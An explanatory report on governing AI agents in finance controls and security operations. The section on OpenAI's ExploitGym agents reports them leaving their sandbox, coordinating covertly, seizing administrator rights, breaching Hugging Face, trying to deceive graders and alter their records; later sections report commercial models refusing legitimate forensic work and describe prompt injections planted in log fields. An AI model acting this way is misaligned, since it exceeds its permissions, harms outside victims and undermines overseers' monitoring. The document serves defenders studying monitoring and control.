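Under the definition COSO adopts, a company relies on AI when its management uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. If the agent matches the invoice to the order and a colleague approves the payment after looking only at the agent's result, the company is relying on the agent. COSO then expects a record of the agent's instructions, settings and model version, a reason for the size of any sample, an account of how staff resolved exceptions, and enough stored evidence to support the control. If the colleague repeats the match herself,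 for every invoice or for a sample, and documents it, the company isn't relying on the agent and may need less evidence about it.

This distinction is sensible, but it gives companies an awkward choice. They can repeat every match and lose much of the time the agent saved, or they can rely on the agent, which means storing records that a provider may not supply, such as the exact version of the model that read an invoice last March.

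The guidance is voluntary, but EisnerAmper, an accounting firm, expects external auditors to refer to it increasingly when they assess controls over AI. According to figures cited by Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject, only 25% of organisations have a fully implemented AI governance programme and only 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous agents.

### Approval by habit

A process check depends on the person who carries it out. Suppose the agent prepares 300 payments a day, and one in 3,000 has the wrong bank account. If a colleague takes a minute to approve each one, she spends five hours a day on it and sees a wrong account about once every ten working days. She soon starts approving payments out of habit. The audit file still records her approvals, so the company may be worse off than if it knew that nobody was checking.

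Defenders of process checks reply that she should instead review the payments going to recently changed accounts. If these are 1% of payments, she has three a day, and they include every wrong account of the kind in the example. About one in 30 of them is wrong, compared with one in 3,000 of all payments. She can spend ten minutes on each, including the call, and finish in half an hour. The other 297 payments can go through automatic checks, and someone can review a sample later. The automatic checks or the sample would then have to catch some errors, such as a wrong amount.

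The design of the approval step also matters. She can click a button marked "approve" without calling anyone, but if she has to enter which number she rang and who answered, she must either make the call or lie. The company can then compare her answers with its telephone records.

The company can also measure her attention, much as Salesforce planned to test its detector with planted attacks. Every few weeks, someone adds a fake request to change bank details to her queue, and a later control stops any money from leaving. If she approves three out of ten, the check is much weaker than someone reading the procedure would expect. Staff should know that such tests happen. If managers use the results to punish people, approvers will probably start refusing everything unfamiliar.

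### A second approver that is the same model

An AI agent that approves another agent's work doesn't get bored, but it may add little protection if both use the same model. Suppose the model misses one wrong account in 20. If a second approver made its mistakes independently, both would miss only one in 400. But a second copy of the model, reading the same invoice, is likely to miss most of what the first missed, so the combined miss rate could stay close to one in 20. A hidden instruction in the invoice is worse, because it can manipulate both copies at once.

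COSO is open to using AI to check AI. Its approaches include comparing independent models and comparing a model's output with that of a conventional program that follows fixed rules. A model from another provider should help with some errors, but it is less reassuring as a defence against attackers, because participants in Gray Swan's competition succeeded against all 13 models they attacked.

The fixed program is more promising. It can compare the account on the payment with the one the company used last time, and hold the payment if they differ. Text hidden in an invoice can't change the result, because the program doesn't read it. But the program can't verify whether the toolmaker has changed banks, so a person still has to ring the toolmaker to check.

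Two agents with different names may not amount to segregation of duties. If one administrator writes the instructions for both, she can make the first change an account and the second approve the change. An auditor should ask who can edit each agent's instructions before counting the agents as two approvers.

### Agents that act faster than people can check

An agent could prepare a year's payments in an afternoon, far faster than any team of approvers could review them. If the company makes the agent wait for approval, it loses much of the benefit, and managers will press for a higher approval threshold. If the agent doesn't have to wait, an error can affect hundreds of suppliers before anyone reviews the first payment.

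COSO advises companies choosing a control to consider how fast harm could spread and how hard it would be to detect. In practice, that mostly means slowing down the few actions that can't be undone. An invoice agent, for example, can sort, match and draft at full speed because drafts are easy to delete. Payments go out in one batch at four o'clock, and any payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed waits until the next day, which makes little difference to a supplier on 30-day terms.

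Software can enforce a cap without waiting for anyone. For example, it could stop the agent once it has changed five suppliers' accounts in a day, or pause an export once it passes 1,000 records. The company has to base these caps on its normal level of activity, and will sometimes get them wrong. A merger between two large suppliers might produce 50 genuine changes in a morning, and someone would have to be available to lift the cap.

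Some actions are too urgent for a person to approve first. When a customer reports a stolen card, the bank's assistant needs to freeze it at once, and a fraud filter has to clear or block a payment while the shopper is at the till. For card freezes, the bank can let the assistant act immediately, have an employee review the freezes later that day, and give customers a phone number to call if the assistant freezes the wrong card.

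## Whether monitoring catches AI misbehaviour in time: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

A monitoring alert prevents harm only if somebody reads it and stops the agent in time. Likewise, an employee who reviews an agent's card freezes at the end of the day can only undo them. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test of whether people act on alerts in time, because the owner of the agents and their victim both published dated accounts.

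OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to find and exploit weaknesses in programs. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment, with some of its usual safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Without being told to, the agents left that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they had inferred that the test's answers might be there. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

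### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said that agents in training runs had begun in May to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service that supplied them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and saw agents reach the internet without permission, but OpenAI describes no response to either.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

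OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The scanning may have looked like a benign positive, because an agent has to scan systems in a hacking test. But the shared service wasn't the agents' target, and they had taken administrator rights over it the evening before. Staff learned of this eight days later, more or less by accident. The agents used the service so heavily that it broke down late on 4 July, and the people restoring it found an unauthorised account.

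They opened a security incident on 5 July, took the service offline, and had a rebuilt version running early the next morning. They also closed the weaknesses they had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents reached the internet again through a weakness nobody had known about.

In the table, "the breach" means the moment when a Hugging Face server first gave the agents confidential data. Times are in UTC.

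| Date | Event | Time from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI sees the messages and the internet access | About 46 days before |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads to ExploitGym, and the run continues | 14 days before |
| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident | 5 days 9 hours before |
| 6 July, 01:16 | The rebuilt service goes online | 5 days 3 hours before |
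| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 3 days 5 hours before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The breach | |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert | 8 days 7 hours after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach | 9 days after |

The rebuilt service kept the agents off the internet for less than 47 hours, and cyber evaluations ran for at most a day of that time. OpenAI's log shows three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the service about 12 hours after the rebuild. OpenAI lists several preventive measures from those two days, such as removing a shared credential, but no new alert. An alert on failed attempts would have given staff a reason to postpone the restart.

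The alert on 19 July concerned odd account activity inside OpenAI, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

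Stopping everything took much longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, which shows why a company needs a complete inventory of its models.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The breach began on Saturday 11 July, and within 26 minutes Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board. By 22:43 that evening, a stolen credential had given the agents administrator access to several groups of servers, because a shared account had far too much access. These details come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, just under 58 hours after the breach began. Hugging Face's security team had by then cut the agents' network access.

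Hugging Face already used language models to triage its alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this system linked separate signals, which revealed the break-in. But according to noze's summary, several layers of security, including the SIEM, had produced signals, the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been, and nobody had a single picture of the attack while it was under way. Both accounts can be true if the system linked the signals late.

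Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the time when the company first paged a responder. The repairs it lists include alerting that "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that paging was slower that weekend.

Any SOC would have struggled with the number of events. The agents took about 7,700 of their recorded actions on the Saturday alone. If each had raised an alert and an analyst had spent ten minutes on it, the day's alerts would have filled 160 eight-hour shifts. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a link-blog post by skybrian, quotes a passage in which Hugging Face writes that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the breach and former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, adds in a post for SANS that the early probes individually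 fell below the thresholds for escalation. He recommends planting fake credentials and servers. No employee has a reason to use these, so a single attempt justifies paging a responder at any hour.

AI was more clearly useful after the attack. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to put them in order, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic, which the attacking agents had scrambled.

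The investigators were also lucky to retrieve the agents' own logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. They reconstructed the actions largely from these logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's technical timeline on this. Another victim may have only its own records. SANS reports that even with this evidence, the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't distinguish the test's scattered code from real malware.

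### How the two teams made the connection

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with an outside company. The responders asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two. Hugging Face also said that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had come up in its own investigation. If Hugging Face had already found the name by 17 July, the two teams might have made the connection three days sooner by sharing their findings then.

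OpenAI notified Hugging Face nine days after the breach began and the public after ten. Hugging Face took five days to tell the public, three of them after the intrusion had ended. Hugging Face also acted faster to contain the breach. It cut the agents off within two and a half days, whereas OpenAI began to stop the tests more than 11 days after the agents had regained internet access.

### Commercial models refused the forensic work

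Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

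Hugging Face did not name a provider in its first announcement. The Indian Express article *OpenAI’s AI agent went ‘rogue’ and hacked another company* mentions tools "from OpenAI or Anthropic". According to noze's summary, the later technical timeline names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The refusals were not necessarily a design mistake, because a criminal can also claim to be investigating an attack, and a provider that accepts the claim may help him improve his tools. Hugging Face writes that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic give approved defenders access to their most capable cyber models through special programmes, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. A CISO could apply to such a programme before an incident, but its rules may change, and the company would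 still have to send its logs to an outside provider.

Lee thinks a fallback has to be a tested model, not a procedure for requesting exceptions. A sensible test would be to give the model logs from a past incident that the SOC already understands, then check what it refuses, misses or invents. Cost is a problem for smaller companies. One reader of Hugging Face's announcement asked what companies without powerful servers should do, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small machines. A company should test that setup first, since it may be too slow for 17,000 events. It could also pay an incident response firm that has a suitable model.

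### Thirty minutes to notify and thirty to decide

Under new internal rules set out in its August report, OpenAI is extending chain-of-thought monitoring, with the goal of covering every job in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour.

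The people paged may end the experiment. They are expected to pause it unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it, although the responders had established that the alert was genuine. Under the new rules, staff should pause by default if a severe alert is genuine or if they cannot explain it within half an hour. This depends on someone having classed the alert as severe, and OpenAI was still writing the criteria for that in August. It said they would cover behaviours including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

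The rules can be tested against the timeline in OpenAI's report. If staff had treated the alert at 12:03 on 19 July as severe and met both targets, they would have paused the tests by 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. On 11 July, the agents were sharing Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes into the breach, so a pause within an hour could have protected Hugging Face only if an earlier sign had prompted it.

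Stopping an experiment when staff don't clear a severe alert within half an hour can also halt harmless work. Suppose the monitors raise 20 severe alerts a day, nearly all of them false, and staff can clear only 18 in time. Two experiments then stop every day, usually without good reason, and researchers will ask for a higher threshold. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for its monitors, so it's hard to know how long the rule will last in its present form.

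OpenAI also promises to clarify who has the authority in such incidents to make decisions such as pausing the activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving the return to service. In August, its list of these decisions did not yet include names or job titles.

### OpenAI's claim about its present monitoring

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI is assessing its own system here, and it adjusted that system after studying the incident, but the claim is plausible. The agents had been back on the internet for three days by then, and OpenAI found that the models were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automated graders. The models also tried to alter their records, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected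 the logs its monitors read.

But later models may write down less, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests, so a monitor that works on the July models might miss the same behaviour in later ones.

Paging staff earlier might not have been enough. OpenAI's staff received a genuine alert two weeks before the breach and traced it to the right test. A second alert with a day to spare would have helped only if whoever received it had reacted differently, so the rule about pausing matters more than the better monitor.

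OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine part of the record at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the period from 26 June to 13 July. It leaves out the signs in May and the five and a half hours on 19 July, so there is least outside confirmation for some of the dates that matter most to a SOC.

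### Negligence or hindsight

Jake Williams, a member of the IANS faculty, says OpenAI's security team "very clearly knew" that its agents were exploiting the shared service, yet didn't add the monitoring that would have revealed further attempts. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit thinks the report makes OpenAI look worse, although she is glad the company published it. She also says that it gives other defenders little they can use, and that OpenAI could have funded a public working group on new controls.

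OpenAI replies, in effect, that several unlikely things happened together. Its environment had controls on network access, but the agents coordinated in ways it didn't expect, found flaws that nobody knew about and used indirect routes. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at the time of the July rebuild, or did not grasp its significance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though IANS quotes the sentence with "should have" instead of "could have".

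Williams has the stronger argument. The coordination was no longer unexpected in July, because one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June. OpenAI lacked a way for their knowledge to reach the people who decided to restart the tests. Still, a company can't be expected to know about an undiscovered flaw, and taking the service offline on the day of the discovery was a quick response.

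Negligence may also matter in law. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A reader replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the case looked more like recklessness. This exchange took place three weeks before OpenAI described the alert of 27 June in its August report.

### What could have stopped the agents

The breach offers a good deal of support for extending existing security programmes. Hugging Face calls the weaknesses familiar, such as overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes the same point and recommends the usual remedies, including least privilege and isolation. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, says that its detection rules already watch for this kind of behaviour. That may be true, but Hugging Face's SIEM produced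 signals too. The existing tools were monitoring the right places, and the hard part was linking thousands of weak signals before Monday.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee helped write, argues that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. Like IANS, it recommends that companies treat each agent as a privileged insider. That fits what happened at OpenAI, where the SOC's usual evidence was enough to find the agents. On 27 June, an analyst could see that something was scanning the network without access to a model's reasoning.

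Model specialists would have noticed other signs, none of which would appear in a SIEM. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. During training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards for getting round its environment instead of doing the task as intended. Someone who understood the test could have removed the doubtful tasks or shortened the runs. Either would have been much easier than rebuilding a network, though OpenAI would have learned less about the most its models can do.

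A business-process control would have fitted best on 7 July, when the cyber evaluations resumed. Restarting a test after a security incident is like releasing a payment, because once the agents are running they can do harm faster than anyone can react. OpenAI could have required approval from someone outside the evaluation team, after written answers to three questions: what the agents had been trying to reach, whether anyone had seen this behaviour before, and which alert would fire if they tried again. The second question might have brought out what the internal team saw in May.

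The same person would need the authority both to stop a run and to refuse a restart. According to SANS, the post-mortem recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that someone be authorised in advance to shut it down. This is fairly easy to arrange for a laboratory test, where a mistaken pause wastes some computing time and delays the result. It is harder for the bank with the customer-service assistant, which would need its telephone staff ready for every pause.

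## How much of the SOC's work AI can be trusted with

After the July break-in, Hugging Face's analysis agents did in hours what usually takes people days. Many people who run or supply SOCs conclude that attacks now move too fast for human triage, and that AI should close alerts and block intruders on its own. A leader at Strike48, which sells AI agents to SOCs, says in the press release *Mind the Trust Gap* that security teams "don't have time to wait for the perfect agentic solution".

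Others worry more about AI's mistakes. If it wrongly closes an alert, an intruder may carry on unnoticed because nobody looks at the alert again. It may also stop the business itself by blocking legitimate activity.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One analyst thought that acting late was the greater risk, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. A SOC manager pointed out that isolating a critical server or blocking a genuine partner disrupts the business. Both may be right, because they had different actions in mind. How much a SOC can trust AI also depends on how often it misjudges an alert, which researchers have begun to measure.

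### Five agents and 1,247 alerts

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built ALERT-BENCH, a test of first-tier triage. They replayed the logs of a four-day attack scenario through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 alerts, of which the attack had caused 225 and the other 1,022 were harmless. An agent received one alert at a time and no other evidence. It could search the SIEM for related records, and then had to escalate the alert to a person or dismiss it.

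The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some of the counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Design | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 | 65 |
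| ReAct | Chooses each search in the light of the last result | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision | 122 | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its decision | 158 | 69 |

The simplest design did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst design missed 70.2%, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert.

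One reason is that the agents treated an empty search as a sign of safety. When none of ReAct's searches found a record, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. But a search can come back empty because the agent chose the wrong hour or looked for a web address that the attacker requested only once. This habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. Those 211 are about a third of all the misses, so empty searches don't explain all of them.

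Self-review did more harm than good. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, 79 of which had been right, and Chain-of-Verification changed 157, of which 132 had been right. Self-Refine's mistakes were mostly escalations of harmless alerts, while Chain-of-Verification's were mostly dismissals of real attacks. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had found no new record and had only reinterpreted information it already had.

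The agents also didn't investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. A careful analyst would, because a colleague will check an escalated alert but probably nobody will check a dismissed one.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a newer model might miss fewer attacks. Tsegai and colleagues didn't run the five designs on one, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

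### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent system, AIDA, to correct these faults. It splits the work among three AI agents and one ordinary program:

1. The Strategist, an AI agent, reads the alert and decides what evidence it needs.
2. The Executor, which contains no language model, runs each search and adds the result to a ledger that no agent can overwrite. It records an empty search differently from one that failed to run.
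3. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to commit itself to a decision and cite the ledger entries that support it.
4. The Adversary sees the alert, the decision and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It points out anything that contradicts the decision and any evidence that is missing.
5. The Judge weighs the decision and the challenge against the ledger. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss, it needs a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert. It can order another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

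In one example, an employee's mail account signed in seven times in three minutes from one address inside the company. The Strategist classified this as an attacker's script with 0.95 confidence. The Adversary responded that the ledger contained no failed sign-ins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA wrongly dismissed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and correctly dismissed 1,010 harmless ones. It escalated the other 230, of which 218 came from the attack, so an analyst would have had to read 18.4% of the alerts. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $1,100 a day.

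The argument between the agents seems to have contributed less than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly cancelling a false alarm. It never caught an attack that the Strategist would have dismissed, and it never ordered a second round of argument.

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. Tsegai and colleagues ran parts of AIDA on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from the attack. The Strategist alone caught 50 attack alerts and raised five false alarms. The full system also caught 50 and raised only one false alarm, but it processed more than five times as much text. The Strategist is instructed to treat dismissal as the riskier decision and not to take an empty search as proof that an alert is harmless. A SOC can give the same instructions to a much cheaper agent.

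### The two web-server rules

AIDA's result looks less impressive given that, according to the paper's own table, two detection rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Rule 31101, which fires when a web server returns a certain kind of error, raised 187 of the attack alerts. Rule 31151, which fires when one source causes many such errors, raised 33.

| Method | Attack alerts missed | False alarms |
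|---|---|---|
| Best of the five designs | 91 | 1 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 |
| Escalate every alert from the two rules and dismiss the rest | 5 | 0 |

A filter without AI would therefore have beaten AIDA on this sample. The comparison is a little unfair, because only someone who has seen the answers could write the filter. The filter would also work poorly for most companies, since badly written but harmless programs cause web-server errors too.

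The sample had no such harmless errors, which limits how far the result generalises. Much of a first-tier analyst's work is telling apart two alerts from the same rule, one caused by an intruder and the other by a colleague. ALERT-BENCH gives little evidence of whether AIDA can do that for web-server errors, which make up nearly all of the attacks tested. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Those instructions say that, for scanning, the alert's own text may be the only evidence. That advice is sound, but it suits this sample especially well.

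The remaining five attack alerts are more worrying. Three came from a different sort of scan and two from an intruder gaining administrator rights. AIDA missed all three scan alerts and one of the two about administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to calculate a rate, but missing one intruder with administrator rights is worse for a SOC than missing many scans.

A second scenario, with 337 alerts, gives some reassurance. About 20 of the alerts came from an attack that included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught all but one of these and raised two false alarms. But the recordings come from the same collection as the first scenario's. A test on a working SOC's logs, with harmless and malicious alerts triggered by the same rules, would be more convincing.

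*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used investigations from working SOCs. Its team of agents cut the false-positive rate from 24.9% for a single agent to 14.2%, but took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a vendor, and the main results don't include the share of attacks missed. Some of the other favourable evidence is very thin. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a triage agent got a perfect score on six invented alerts, and its whole advantage over fixed rules in catching attacks came from one of those alerts.

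### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how analysts use AI in their daily work. Two doctoral students worked as first-tier analysts in a large university's SOC for about 14 months. They noticed that analysts spent most of a shift copying details between systems and little of it making decisions. So they built an assistant, the Companion, which looks up the evidence and drafts the report that closes the ticket.

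The Companion has read-only tools, so it can search logs and look up a device's owner, but it can't close a ticket or lock an account. It runs on the university's own hardware, so the names and addresses in the logs stay there.

Other analysts could use the Companion for the last four months. At first, they put only three tickets through it in more than four weeks. They didn't trust text that a model might have made up, and one analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted, which the model couldn't have invented. By the last four weeks of the measurements, analysts were using the Companion for nearly half of the SOC's tickets.

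The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets. Analysts reused all or part of the text on 98 (91%), but kept its verdict on only 72 and its recommended action on 74. They closed as harmless 26 of the 40 alerts that the Companion had called uncertain. Fifteen of those 26 involved a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often use it, though the same activity might look suspicious at a bank.

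The 91% measures how useful the drafts were. It is weak evidence of their accuracy, because nobody checked the tickets independently. If the Companion and an analyst both mistook an attack for something harmless, that would count as agreement. The analysts were alert at least some of the time. In one draft, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in none of its evidence, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from.

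Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30 to 50% of their time. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with the analyst's estimate of about 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, which is within that analyst's estimated range for complex tickets but far above the 8 minutes estimated for routine ones. The measured times include interruptions, and the times by hand are the analysts' guesses.

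The three heaviest users handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and they chose which tickets to give the Companion. They may have handled the unusual ones without it. The study took place at a single university, and the people who built the tool judged the results. The study is good evidence that experienced analysts will use an assistant whose work they can check quickly, but the time savings are much less certain.

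### What SOCs allow AI to do

Singh and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one SOC asked language models over ten months. According to Banstola and colleagues, the analysts mainly wanted help with interpreting technical records and with their own writing, and kept the decisions for themselves. Thurner and colleagues report that 31% of the questions were about understanding commands. The analysts averaged only about seven questions each per month, so the study is better evidence about occasional help than about delegation.

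Thurner and colleagues' interviewees set much the same limit. They rated report writing and summaries of new threats as both useful and feasible, and incident analysis as useful but not yet feasible, often because the AI lacked local knowledge. One manager's model kept flagging routine backups as data theft because they were large, encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

The interviewees rated over-reliance as the most serious risk, above invented answers. The same manager described how an analyst skips one check because the model has been right so far, then skips another, until the model is making the decisions and nobody has noticed. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of the complaints about models may be out of date, but the concern about over-reliance is about how analysts behave.

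Surveys by vendors suggest faster adoption. Strike48 polled 534 security and IT leaders, and 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Only 30% let agents act with high or full autonomy, while 23% let them act within set limits and 47% have people carry out or approve each action. The full rise since May is hard to believe because Strike48's earlier survey, *The State of Agentic Security 2026*, had only 100 respondents. *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, by another vendor, Prophet Security, puts deployment at 40%.

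The figures on autonomy also vary with the question and with who answers it. *Chapter 3*, from Darktrace, which sells AI security software, reports a survey in which 14% of security professionals said that AI could take some action against threats without approval. That included 18% of executives but only 9% of threat analysts, who probably know better. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, also from a vendor, cites a survey of 250 people in which 57% of the teams using AI still had a person review every verdict. If reviewers read those verdicts properly, the saving is in gathering evidence, as it was at the university.

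### Attackers write part of the logs

An intruder chooses some of the text that a SOC's AI reads. Logs record the username he types when he tries to sign in and the name his program sends when it visits a website. In the break-in at the pump manufacturer, he could also have chosen the name of the forwarding setting in the clerk's mailbox. An analyst reads this text as evidence, but it can also contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to treat the activity as approved maintenance.

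This form of prompt injection is harder to avoid than most. A company can keep strangers' emails away from an agent that handles payments, but an agent that investigates attacks has to read the traces attackers leave, as *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out. In *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026), researchers planted instructions for the model in log entries before the SIEM received them. These were instructions to put the attacker's address on an approved list, change the firewall or send sensitive alerts outside the organisation. A conference poster from AI Village, a group that studies AI security, describes tests of which log fields carry such text through a SIEM to the agents behind it.

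Read-only tools would stop the change to the firewall. They don't help if the attacker only wants a wrong verdict, as with the bank's fraud filter. AIDA's separate agents may not help much either, since all three read the same ledger. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may influence the evidence, but their experiments don't test this.

A SOC can send the model only the fields it needs and accept only a few fixed answers. This makes manipulation harder, but the discarded text may contain important evidence. A more dependable safeguard is a fixed rule that the model can't override, such as sending every alert about an administrator account to a person. Log text that seems to address an AI model should also raise an alert, because legitimate software would rarely produce it.

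### Where the next analysts will learn

The university's managers gave the Companion only to analysts they considered experienced, so that somebody would catch its errors. These analysts had all worked in the SOC for at least six months and had learned the job by closing tickets by hand, which the Companion now does. Thurner and colleagues found the same difficulty in their interviews. Junior staff seem to gain most from AI's help, but some practitioners thought only experts could reliably spot its mistakes.

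Experienced analysts may lose skills too. Near the end of the university study, one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The same analyst said it left more time to study each ticket in depth, so using it could either weaken or improve analysts' skills.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that 24% of SOC analysts surveyed by Swimlane, which sells security automation, said AI had limited their ability to build skills. In Strike48's survey, 42% of organisations were retraining first-tier analysts to supervise AI agents, and 30% were hiring more entry-level analysts. So these jobs may survive, but analysts who have never triaged alerts will find it hard to supervise an agent that does.

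A SOC could have each junior analyst triage several alerts a day before seeing the AI's verdict. When the two disagreed, the analyst would learn something and would sometimes find a mistake by the AI. Rechecking a few alerts a day would uncover few missed attacks, so the SOC should also plant test attacks, as Salesforce planned to do.

### Which actions can run unattended

The analyst who would lock accounts at once and the manager who worries about servers could probably agree on a rule based on how easily the SOC can undo an action. It might look like this:

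| Action | What it takes to undo | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs, gather evidence, draft a report | Nothing, if the tools are read-only | AI alone |
| Escalate an alert | An analyst closes it after a few minutes' reading | AI alone |
| End a session, lock an ordinary account, isolate one laptop | Staff restore access | AI alone, up to a daily cap, with an immediate message to a person |
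| Close an alert | Someone must first notice the mistake | AI alone for kinds of alert on which it has passed tests, otherwise a person |
| Cut off a server, a supplier or a shared account | Staff restore the connection, but not the lost business | A person, on the AI's advice |
| Wipe a machine or delete data | Impossible, or possible only from backups | Two people |

The table treats locking an account as safer to automate than closing an alert, although a lock causes more annoyance. The owner of a locked account rings the help desk, which brings the lock to someone's attention. An analyst can reopen a closed alert with a click, but in practice nobody will unless something draws attention to it.

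In the break-in at the pump manufacturer, the intruder set up the forwarding at 02:21. AI could have ended his session and locked the account within a minute or so, before he had read many invoices. If it had really been the clerk signing in on holiday, the lock would have kept her out of her email until the morning.

The same action can belong in different rows depending on whom it affects. Locking a hospital doctor's account mid-shift could harm a patient, so a person should decide. The daily cap is there because an attacker who learns what triggers a lock could try to make the AI lock out the whole finance department.

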